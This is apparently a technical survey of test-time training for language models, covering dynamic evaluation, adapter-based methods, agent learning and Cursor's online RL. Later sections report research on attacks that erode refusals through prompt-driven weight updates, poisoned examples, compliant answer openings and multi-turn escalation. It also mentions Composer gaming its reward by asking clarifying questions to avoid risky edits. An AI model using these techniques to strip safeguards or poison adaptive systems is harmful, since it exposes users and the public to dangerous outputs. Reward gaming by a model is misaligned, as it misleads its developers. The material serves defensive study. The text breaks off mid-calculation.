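Surprising text changes the model most. Suppose only two words could come next, and the model gives the one in the text a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two logits is −(1 − p) = −0.9, so a step of size 1 raises the probability to about 0.21. If the probability started at 0.9, the same step size would raise it only to about 0.909.

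An attacker also has more control over a language model than over an image classifier. Whoever writes the training text also chooses the labels, because each word is the label for the words before it. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or harmless.

### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation, the oldest of these methods, trains the model on the text it is processing. After predicting each token t, the model takes a gradient step on ℓ_t, the loss for that token, and continues with the new weights. Halfway through a novel, for example, the model should be better at predicting the characters' names. The changes last until someone resets the weights.

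The benefit of test-time training can be small. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tried it on a toy model that could see only the latest token. The model's predictions improved only slightly, even though the updates were its only way of remembering anything earlier. The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which looks for weights that work well as they are. Such weights may not be a good starting point for further updates.

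### Training on related documents

One way to get more from each update is to find better text to train on. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, built a searchable database from the Pile, a public collection of 210 million text sequences. For each test input, their system does the following:

1. It converts the input into a vector and retrieves the 50 texts with the closest vectors.
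2. It takes one gradient step on each text, starting with the closest. Long texts get one step for each chunk.
3. It applies the updated model to the input and then restores the original weights.

This reduced bits per byte, a rescaled version of the loss, by about 20% across the Pile. Most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours. On computer code, which the small GPT-2 model had hardly seen in training, the reduction was more than 60%. Putting the same neighbours in the prompt helped much less, though the models had not been trained to use retrieved text that way.

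The system used the whole test text to choose its neighbours, including the words it then had to predict. To address this concern, Hardt and Sun repeated the test, searching with the first half of each text and measuring predictions on the second. The result barely changed. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) found that training loss fell as the model trained on more neighbours, though it fluctuated on some datasets, which suggests that some neighbours are less useful than others.

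The user influences this update only indirectly, by writing the query that selects the documents used as training text. The Pile is a fixed collection, but if a company used a live index of web pages or shared files, anyone who could add to the index could write potential training data.

### Training on worked examples

A user can also supply the training data directly. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, studied tasks that come with a few solved examples. They turned those examples into training problems by hiding one answer at a time. If a task has examples A, B and C, the model is trained to solve C after seeing A and B, B after seeing A and C, and A after seeing B and C. The loss is computed on the answers to the examples shown as well as the hidden answer.

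The model learns a new LoRA adapter for each task. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They first fine-tuned their models on synthetic puzzles, then made extra practice problems by rotating, flipping and recolouring each test puzzle's examples. Test-time training raised accuracy by 27.5 percentage points on a sample of 80 puzzles. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning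 tasks with ten worked examples each, test-time training raised accuracy to 57.8%, from 50.5% with ordinary prompting.

Sharing one adapter across tasks lowered accuracy on ARC but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard. Better performance could therefore give a provider a reason to let different tasks, and perhaps different users, update the same weights. Separate adapters keep one task's examples from affecting answers on another task.

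### Lowering perplexity on the input

Most requests don't come with worked examples. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TLM, which trains a LoRA adapter on the questions alone.

As with guessing rotations, practice on one task helps with another only if their gradients agree. For a question x and answer y, one step on the question changes the answer's log-probability by roughly

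η⟨∇log p(x), ∇log p(y|x)⟩

Hu and colleagues measured this inner product on 400 batches of questions and correct answers, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of them. That supports the method for ordinary questions, but a positive inner product only means that the answer becomes more likely, whether or not the provider wants that answer.

TLM gives each input a weight based on its perplexity P(x):

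S(x) = λP(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise

with P₀ = e³ ≈ 20.1 and λ = 0.10. It then lowers S(x)P(x) by changing only the adapter. A question with a perplexity of 15 gets no weight, one with a perplexity of 40 gets 0.20, and one with a perplexity of 200 gets about 1. The Adam optimiser, which TLM uses, scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so an input's weight matters mainly in comparison with the weights of other recent inputs.

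TLM skips familiar text and concentrates on text the model predicts badly, which is almost the reverse of EATA's entropy filter. That makes sense for learning a specialist vocabulary, but it also gives strange inputs the most influence.

The selection rule added little. On medical questions, Llama 3 8B's ROUGE score, which measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, rose from 0.127 to 0.233 without selection and to 0.237 with it. The table shows the results on four subjects.

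| Subject | Frozen | Tent | TLM, offline | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Entropy minimisation severely degraded performance here. Hu and colleagues attribute this to Tent's objective, which does not account for how each word a language model generates depends on the words before it.

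The last two columns differ in when the model adapted, which matters for deployment. In the offline tests, it adapted to the questions before the final evaluation, whereas in the online test it answered questions as they arrived and updated its weights once every 100 inputs. The online gains were only 5% to 14% on three of the subjects, although agriculture improved more than it had offline. Wording overlap is also a weak measure of whether a medical answer is correct. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with exact answers, offline TLM raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7%.

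TLM's update rule doesn't determine how long the adapter lasts. In the online test it carried over from one batch of questions to the next, so on a shared service one user's question could affect another user's answer. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, instead gave each conversation its own adapter φ:

φ_t = U(φ_{t−1}, q_t)

where U is a TLM update on the user's query q_t. The model answers first and then learns from the query, but never from its own reply. When the conversation ends, the system discards the adapter. This confines the effects to one session, but the user still chooses all the training text in that session.

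### Layers that change as the model reads

Some models update their weights while processing a long text. In a standard transformer with full attention, each new token attends to every earlier token, so the compute per token grows with the length of the text. Training on the text is another way to retain information from it, and it keeps the compute per token constant.

In Tandon and colleagues' design, attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens, and updated weights carry information from further back. The model divides the text into batches of b tokens, usually about 1,000, and takes one step per batch:

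W_i = W_{i−1} − η(1/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

where the sum runs over the tokens in batch i. A text of 128,000 tokens thus produces about 128 updates. The step changes only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each of those blocks also has a second, fixed MLP that protects what the model learned in training.

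The rule closely resembles dynamic evaluation, but Tandon and colleagues train the model beforehand to benefit from the updates. Their training minimises ℓ_t(W_{i−1}), the loss after the updates, whereas ordinary training minimises ℓ_t(W₀), the loss with the starting weights. They backpropagate through the updates to find better starting weights. In the toy test, a model trained this way performed almost as well as one with full attention.

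With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, the full design predicted text slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and the updated weights only 6%.

The model also trains on its own output. Once that output fills a batch, the model takes a gradient step on it before writing more. An input that steers the first part of a long answer could therefore affect the weights that produce the rest.

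Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted the idea to existing models. Their method rewrites one matrix in selected MLPs after each chunk of text:

W ← W + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z contains the activations that enter the matrix, and V̂ contains targets built from the embeddings of nearby upcoming tokens. For a single token with activation z and target v, the update adds ηvzᵀ to the matrix. If a similar activation z′ appears later, the matrix's output shifts by ηv(zᵀz′), towards the target built from the tokens that followed z.

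The update doesn't depend on the current value of W, so unlike a step on ordinary prediction loss, it doesn't shrink as the model learns an association. A passage that appears ten times adds roughly the same change ten times, so someone could gain disproportionate influence over the matrix by repeating text. Feng, Luo and colleagues didn't test this, but they do reset the matrix at document boundaries to stop information leaking from one document to the next.

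Two copies of Qwen3-4B had the same additional training, but only one used the updates. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%.

Researchers are still changing the update rule. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the embedding targets with the model's internal state at the next token, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the query. In all these designs, any text in the context can change the weights, including a document the user pasted in without reading.

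### Agents that learn during a task

An agent works through many steps, such as searching files, running commands and reading the results. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, give each agent an adapter that lasts for one task, or "episode". Every five steps, the system trains the adapter on one of three kinds of text:

- the agent's latest reasoning and action
- the latest response from its environment
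- a short summary of its progress.

This creates a feedback loop, because the updated agent helps to produce the next training text. An agent that keeps trying the same failed command will train itself to repeat it. The researchers' method, aTTT, reduces the weight of tokens in phrases that earlier updates have already used:

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

where f is the largest number of times that any three-token phrase containing the token has appeared in earlier updates. New text keeps a weight of 1, and a phrase that has appeared four times gets 0.2. In failed episodes, training without this correction moved the model more than four times as far from its original predictions, as measured by KL divergence.

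On SWE-bench Lite, in which agents fix real software bugs, aTTT raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model from 57.8% to 62.7%. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to as much as 55.7%, depending on the training text. Putting the progress summaries in the prompt didn't help that model, but training on the same summaries raised its success rate to 54.3%. The updates made the household tests take 1.9 times as long.

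No single kind of training text was best for every model, and Wang, Hao and colleagues have no way of choosing one in advance. The choice also affects security. If an agent trains on responses from its environment, someone who writes a web page or code comment can influence its weights without using the service. The repetition rule wouldn't stop this, since it gives full weight to anything new.

In *ReTTT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes lessons from its experience, revises them during the task and trains a temporary adapter on them. This outperformed training on the raw record of the task in all six comparisons, by up to 12.14 percentage points. Writing lessons also adds a step between outside text and the weights, but misleading text could still lead the agent to write a bad lesson.

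### Prototypes and products in late 2026

All the methods described so far are research prototypes, including those from companies such as ByteDance and Kuaishou. Feng, Luo and colleagues call In-Place TTT a step towards continual learning, but this is a research aim and doesn't commit ByteDance to a product. Even the chat service in Feng, Qu and colleagues' November 2026 paper was one they built for their experiments.

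The clearest deployed examples come from Cursor, which retrains two models on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company updates Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

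0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This is reinforcement learning from people's reactions, unlike test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model can reward itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Each user has little influence. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million, so an attacker would need about 330,000 requests to supply 1% of them. Attackers in some image experiments controlled a much larger share, half of the stream, but nobody has shown how much poisoned data Tab could withstand.

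Composer learns from billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle, and Cursor releases a new version only if automated tests find no significant regression. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't mention similar automated tests before each release of Tab.

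Release tests can miss a gradual change in behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. The tests check for a drop in performance, so a model that asks slightly more questions in each version might still pass them.

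Customers can also build test-time training with a commercial fine-tuning service. Antonelli and colleagues did this with a 120-billion-parameter model and estimated that their attack cost less than two dollars, based on the published prices of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. The service runs the training, and the customer chooses the data and decides when to update the model. If the customer automates that process, updates can take effect without anyone reviewing them.

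| Method | How long changes last | Who can influence the data | Status and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | Until a reset | Author of the text | Research; automatic |
| Training on neighbours | One request | User, and anyone who can add to the database | Research; automatic |
| Training on worked examples | One task | Whoever supplies the examples | Research; automatic |
| TLM, online | Across the test stream | Everyone who sends inputs | Research; automatic |
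| TLM with a session adapter | One session | That session's user | Research; automatic |
| End-to-end and In-Place TTT | One context or document | Authors of any text in the context; also the model itself in the end-to-end version | Research; automatic |
| aTTT and ReTTT | One agent task | User, agent and authors of material the agent reads | Research; automatic |
| Fine-tuning service | As long as the customer keeps the adapter | Customer and the customer's data sources | Product; review is up to the customer |
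| Cursor Tab | All users, until the next version | All users, by accepting or rejecting suggestions | Product; frequent releases |
| Composer | All users, until the next version | All users, through their reactions | Product; automated tests before release |

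## How prompt-based updates weaken a language model's refusals

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the highest score for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2 7B Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps.

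Training on harmless data also weakened refusals somewhat. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

Later models are no more resistant to training on harmful examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained adapters for six open models on 100 harmful examples each. The models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before training and at most 6% afterwards.

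### Why the first few words matter

Most refusals begin with the same few phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also reports that making the base Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

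Before safety training, a model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so the training only has to change how an answer starts. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the model predicts the rest well, so the later words produce small gradients and most of the training signal comes from the opening.

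Refusals are easy to remove because training changes a model most when the text is improbable to it, and a safety-trained model assigns very low probability to an agreeable reply to a dangerous request. When a model is trained on such a reply, the opening words therefore cause the largest changes. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

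A toy example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an answer can open only by refusing or agreeing, and the model starts with a 1% probability of agreeing. Each step trains it towards agreeing, with a step size of 1 on the gap between the two logits.

| Steps | Probability of agreeing | Chance that at least one of ten answers agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 24% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 50% |
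| 3 | 15.5% | 81% |
| 4 | 29.9% | 97% |
| 6 | 59.5% | over 99.9% |

Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely word, it would keep refusing until the sixth step. Someone who can ask for ten answers would have an even chance of success after two steps. Small updates can therefore raise ASR@10 well before they change the model's default answer.

The fixed phrases that open refusals are also a weakness. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, trained models on harmless answers that began with a refusal phrase but then helped. This training broke the link between starting a refusal and finishing it, and substantially lowered safety scores across 16 models, including closed ones from the Gemini and GPT families.

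The models still seem able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each original model, and it could still separate the two kinds of request after the attack. Models without safety training separated them almost as well, so this ability mostly comes from pretraining. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning, a signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but a signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without retraining.

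Lee and colleagues tried to protect refusals in Llama 3.1 8B by freezing the layers that produce them, 18 of the model's 32. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusals to 1% or less by changing the remaining layers. Freezing did help when there were only ten harmful examples.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Training on some harmless examples weakens a model's refusals far more than training on others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the most damaging ones using a first-order argument that an example should be dangerous if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of a harmful answer. The same argument explains why training a model to predict image rotations can help it recognise dogs.

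That rule alone ranked the examples badly. Llama 2 7B Chat fulfilled 46.6% of harmful requests after training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, and 53.1% after training on the 100 with the lowest. He and colleagues then also compared each example with safe answers to the same harmful requests:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g(z) is the example's normalised gradient, and g_harm and g_safe are average gradients for harmful and safe answers. With this score, the top 100 examples gave a success rate of 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. Random examples gave 13.0%, and 100 openly harmful ones gave 65.8%. The subtraction probably matters because an update can make a harmful answer and a refusal more likely at the same time, and the model's behaviour depends on which gains more.

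The most damaging examples were often lists or mathematics problems, which no content filter would flag.

Another kind of risky example is a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses, paired with a helpful answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, created such requests by adding alarming words to ordinary instructions. Training on instructions with the words scattered throughout raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase to 69%. With the same words in a block at the end, the share was only 5%, even though the model had initially refused both sets about equally often. The model can easily learn to ignore a block in a fixed place, whereas scattered words seem to teach it to refuse less in general. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the difference is large. It suggests that a toxicology teacher who trains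 a model to stop refusing legitimate questions about poisons might weaken its other refusals too.

Researchers disagree about how much gradient direction explains. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples could raise attack success to as much as 85.7%, and that choosing examples with high gradient conflict, with low conflict or at random made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.0% for random examples in He and colleagues' test, although the models and their safety training were different. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that the first steps can avoid the directions that matter for safety, while the curvature of the loss bends later steps towards them. A gradient comparison at the start does not detect this effect. In that paper's theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so the effect should matter less for a few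 test-time steps than for a long fine-tuning run.

### Three ways to influence one request

Antonelli and colleagues tried test-time training on seven open models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with 50 harmful requests. They compared three kinds of influence:

- The model trains only on the plain request.
- The user supplies five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of an answer that agrees to help.
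- The user supplies an agreeable opening for the request that the model is about to answer.

None of the training text included a full harmful answer, and the system restored the original weights after each request. The table shows average ASR@10 across the seven models with adapter training. The last row uses the best-performing number of steps for each model.

| Gradient steps | Plain request | Five harmful examples | Opening for this request |
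|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Best for each model | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

The paper's headline averages of 17%, 95% and 93% come from the last row. For the plain request, picking the best result after the fact raised the average considerably, since no single number of steps averaged more than 12.9%. The models also varied widely. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 38% and Llama 3 8B from 2% to 22%, but Gemma 7B never exceeded its starting 10%. So training on a plain harmful request can weaken refusals, but not reliably. But Antonelli and colleagues tuned the training settings for the third attack, and settings tuned for the plain request might weaken refusals more. They also used different settings for each number of steps, so the rows aren't successive stages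 of one training run.

The results for attacker-supplied text don't depend on choosing the best number of steps for each model. Using five steps on harmful examples for every model gave almost the same average.

Large models resisted only the plain request:

| Model | No training | Plain request | Five harmful examples | Opening for this request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
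| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b, through Tinker | – | 0% | 100% | 98% |

The last row comes from Thinking Machines' commercial fine-tuning service. Training on the plain request had no effect on the smaller Qwen3 8B there either. Protection in the service probably wasn't the reason, because that model's ASR@10 was also only 2% after five or ten steps on the researchers' own machines.

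Antonelli and colleagues checked whether training was responsible by putting the same five harmful examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Average ASR@10 was 10.9%, compared with 94.9% after five training steps. Without training, five of the seven models refused every request.

Training on examples about one subject also weakened refusals on other subjects. The researchers sorted the requests into five categories, including cybercrime and harassment, and trained four models on examples from one category at a time. ASR@10 was above 85% for almost every combination of training and test category. The models seem to have learned to comply with requests in general. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous also fell from 12.8% to 0.7%. Llama 3 8B doesn't fit this pattern, since its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 30.0% to 57.8% after five steps.

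### Broken answers that look harmful

Training a model hard on a few words can make it repeat the agreeable opening over and over, produce gibberish, or write numbered steps with nothing in them. These outputs are useless to an attacker, but a language model acting as judge may still classify them as harmful because they start by agreeing to the request. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs, and their usual judge classified all 50 as harmful.

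Their correction, which they call validity-aware scoring, adds a second judge that checks whether a response is a real, coherent answer, regardless of whether it is safe. An attack counts as successful only if the response passes this check and the first judge also rates it harmful.

The researchers tested the correction on 300 answers that people had labelled, plus the 50 broken ones. A filter with fixed rules, such as a limit on repetition, caught 45 of the broken answers but missed five that had a neat layout and unfilled blanks. The second judge caught all 50. At first it also rejected some genuine answers because the benchmark had cut them off after 150 tokens, so the researchers told it to ignore the cutoff.

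The usual judge was right on 91.0% of the original 300 answers and 78.0% of the enlarged set of 350. The paper's warning that standard judges can overestimate ASR by up to 13 percentage points apparently comes from this drop. But the size of the drop depends on how many broken outputs the researchers added, because the judge got 273 answers right in both sets. The test shows that the judge fails on broken outputs, but it doesn't measure how much they would have inflated any particular attack's score.

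With the second judge, accuracy on the enlarged set was 92.3%. The remaining errors include 21 harmless answers that the first judge misclassified as harmful, so the corrected scores may still be a little high.

A bigger problem with simpler scoring methods is that they can count safe answers as successes. Some studies, including Wang, Hu and colleagues' test with alarming words, count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with a safety classifier on about 91,000 answers to harmful requests, and the results differed for 11% of them. In nine out of ten of those cases, the answer contained no recognised refusal but the classifier rated it safe. For example, a model might lecture the user on the law without saying that it won't help.

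### An adapter that learns during a conversation

The most effective attacks on single requests work only if the service trains on answers, or at least the opening words of answers, that the user supplies. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who can only chat with a service that trains a TLM session adapter on the user's queries alone.

For each of 100 harmful goals, a separate language model wrote a sequence of 12 queries in advance. The first is harmless, the next ten move towards the goal in small steps, and the last asks for it outright. The service trains on only the first 11, then answers the twelfth.

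A gradual conversation can get past a model's refusals even if its weights never change. Feng and colleagues therefore sent every sequence to the same model twice, once with updates on and once with them off. A judge scored the final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or higher counted as a success.

| Model | Greedy, updates off | Greedy, updates on | ASR@10, updates off | ASR@10, updates on |
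|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 13.00 percentage points under greedy decoding and ASR@10 by 22.25 points. For the two Qwen models, the conversation alone accounted for most of the attack's success. The conversation alone was less effective against Llama and Gemma, and switching on updates more than doubled their ASR@10.

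The judge's labels matched human labels on 192 of 200 answers. The other eight were harmless answers that it labeled harmful, so the success rates are probably slightly too high. The same judge scored both conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference in their success rates.

### Which text has to enter the adapter

Any training might disturb a model's refusals, whatever the text. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept the conversation the same but trained the adapter on something else after each reply. The averages over the four models are:

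| Text used for training | ASR@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| The attacker's queries | 66.0% |
| Harmless queries on the same topic | 43.5% |
| Harmful queries on another topic | 48.3% |
| Unrelated harmless instructions | 43.5% |

Results for individual models changed by up to 11 points in either direction, but neither kind of harmless text had any effect on average. Most of the increase occurred only when the text was both harmful and on topic. This suggests that the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't necessarily carry over to a service like this one. Those fine-tuning runs used more examples and, more importantly, trained on answers as well as questions.

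The order of the queries mattered, but updates helped the attacker in other orders too. When the researchers shuffled the first 11 queries, success rates fell both with and without updates, and updates added 16 to 26 points to ASR@10. When they reversed the queries, updates added 3 to 15 points. These tests changed the conversation and the training sequence together, so they can't show which of the two made the original order effective.

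The researchers also made the final request twelve times in a row. Updates then changed ASR@10 by no more than two points on three of the models, but raised it from 4% to 26% on Llama. TLM normally skips familiar text, but this changed the original attack's success rates by at most four points because almost all the attack queries were unfamiliar enough to train on.

Updates can also weaken refusals indirectly. If an updated model gives more compliant replies early in a conversation, those replies stay in the history and may encourage it to comply at the end. To separate this effect from the direct one, Feng and colleagues swapped conversation histories and adapters between sessions on Qwen3 8B. Each cell gives the greedy success rate, then ASR@10.

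| Conversation before the final request | Original weights | Adapter after 11 updates |
|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the session with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

The adapter raised success rates with every history, so the weight changes account for part of the effect. But the changed conversation contributed more to ASR@10. Swapping in only the conversation from the updated session raised ASR@10 from 67% to 80%, while swapping in only the adapter raised it to 71%. The adapter's effect was much clearer with no conversation, where it raised the success rate from 5% to 35%.

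Updates did not consistently help two other indirect attacks. One keeps its queries harmless until the last turn and reaches the harmful subject by analogy. Updates changed its ASR@10 by between −16 and +4 points, depending on the model. The other asks seemingly innocent questions about a person or group connected with the harmful goal, and none of its results changed by more than 2.5 points. This fits the finding that harmless text has little effect, but both attacks had only four updates instead of 11, which may account for some of the difference.

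### Why the effect stays close to the request

Feng and colleagues explain the importance of topic with a first-order argument. Let y be a possible answer to the final query q_T, and C_T the conversation before it. The adapter starts at φ₀ and changes by Δφ_t after query t. The updates then change the answer's log-probability by roughly

log p_{φ_{T−1}}(y | C_T, q_T) − log p_{φ₀}(y | C_T, q_T) ≈ Σ ⟨Δφ_t, ∇_φ log p_{φ₀}(y | C_T, q_T)⟩

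where the sum runs over the first T − 1 queries. Each inner product measures whether the update after one query happened to move the adapter in a direction that makes y more likely. Hu and colleagues had found that training on a question nearly always makes its correct answer more likely. Queries that come close to the final request should do the same for an answer that fulfils it, and unrelated queries should contribute little.

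The results with replacement text agree with this, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure the inner products themselves. The argument also leaves out the competing answer. A query about a dangerous topic could make a refusal more likely as well, as He and colleagues' ranking problem suggests. For a compliant answer y_c and a refusal y_r, the quantity that matters is closer to

Σ ⟨Δφ_t, ∇_φ log p_{φ₀}(y_c | C_T, q_T) − ∇_φ log p_{φ₀}(y_r | C_T, q_T)⟩

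This may help explain why repeating the final request had so little effect on most models, even though no text could be closer to the topic. At the start, the models were most likely to refuse that request, and repeating it probably filled the conversation with refusals.

The adapter's effect was largely specific to its own session's request. Without any conversation, and under greedy decoding, Qwen3 8B with its original weights fulfilled 1% of the final requests. With an attacked adapter, it fulfilled 8% when each request came from the adapter's own session, but only 2.1% when the request came from one of the other 99 sequences. Antonelli and colleagues' harmful examples weakened refusals across almost every category, probably because they included the start of a compliant answer, which is much the same for any request, whereas a query mostly teaches the model about its own subject.

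If a service kept such an adapter after the session ended, one attack would therefore probably have little effect on the model's answers on other subjects. Feng and colleagues didn't test a single adapter that keeps learning from many attackers with different goals.

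## What majority-vote rewards reinforce

The attacks on prompt-based updates work because the attacker's words enter the training text. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and outsiders supply only the questions. An attacker can still choose questions that tend to produce a particular kind of answer.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the standard method. For each question x, the system does the following:

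1. It samples 64 answers from the model.
2. It extracts the final result from each one and takes the most common result, ŷ, as the pseudo-label.
3. It gives each answer y a reward R(y) of 1 if its result matches ŷ, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It updates the weights on 32 of the answers, so that rewarded answers become more likely.

The update is

θ ← θ + η E[R(y)∇log p_θ(y|x)]

where E is the average over sampled answers. In practice, Zuo and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the same question, so answers outside the majority also become less likely. If all the answers agree, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

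The gains in reasoning can be large. The table shows accuracy before and after training on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
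| Qwen3 8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

These models were trained on each mathematics set 10 to 80 times before the final test on the same questions. Zuo and colleagues leave live streams of questions to future work.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 25.9% accuracy with answers averaging 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it reached 71.2% with answers averaging 624 tokens. Finishing more answers can't be the whole explanation, since gains on one benchmark also carried over to others.

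The method can work even when the majority vote is usually wrong. Suppose 10 of the 64 answers share one wrong number, 2 are right, and the other 52 are all different wrong numbers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those 52 answers still get zero reward, as they would with the true label, so 81% of the rewards are correct. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on AIME 2024, the majority vote was initially right only 37% of the time, while 92% of the rewards were correct.

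### A vote between refusing and complying

Scattered mistakes don't protect against a wrong label when there are only two possible results, because every reward is then wrong. A harmful request can come close to this case if we count each answer only as refusing or complying.

Suppose each of the 64 answers refuses with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Refusal wins the vote about 93% of the time, loses about 4%, and ties the rest. If the probability of refusing is 0.4, refusal wins about 4% of the time.

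Let p be the probability of refusing. When refusal wins, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the gap between the two logits is p(1 − p), or 0.24 here. When compliance wins, it is −0.24. The average change for a step of size 1 is therefore

0.24 × (0.93 − 0.04) ≈ 0.21

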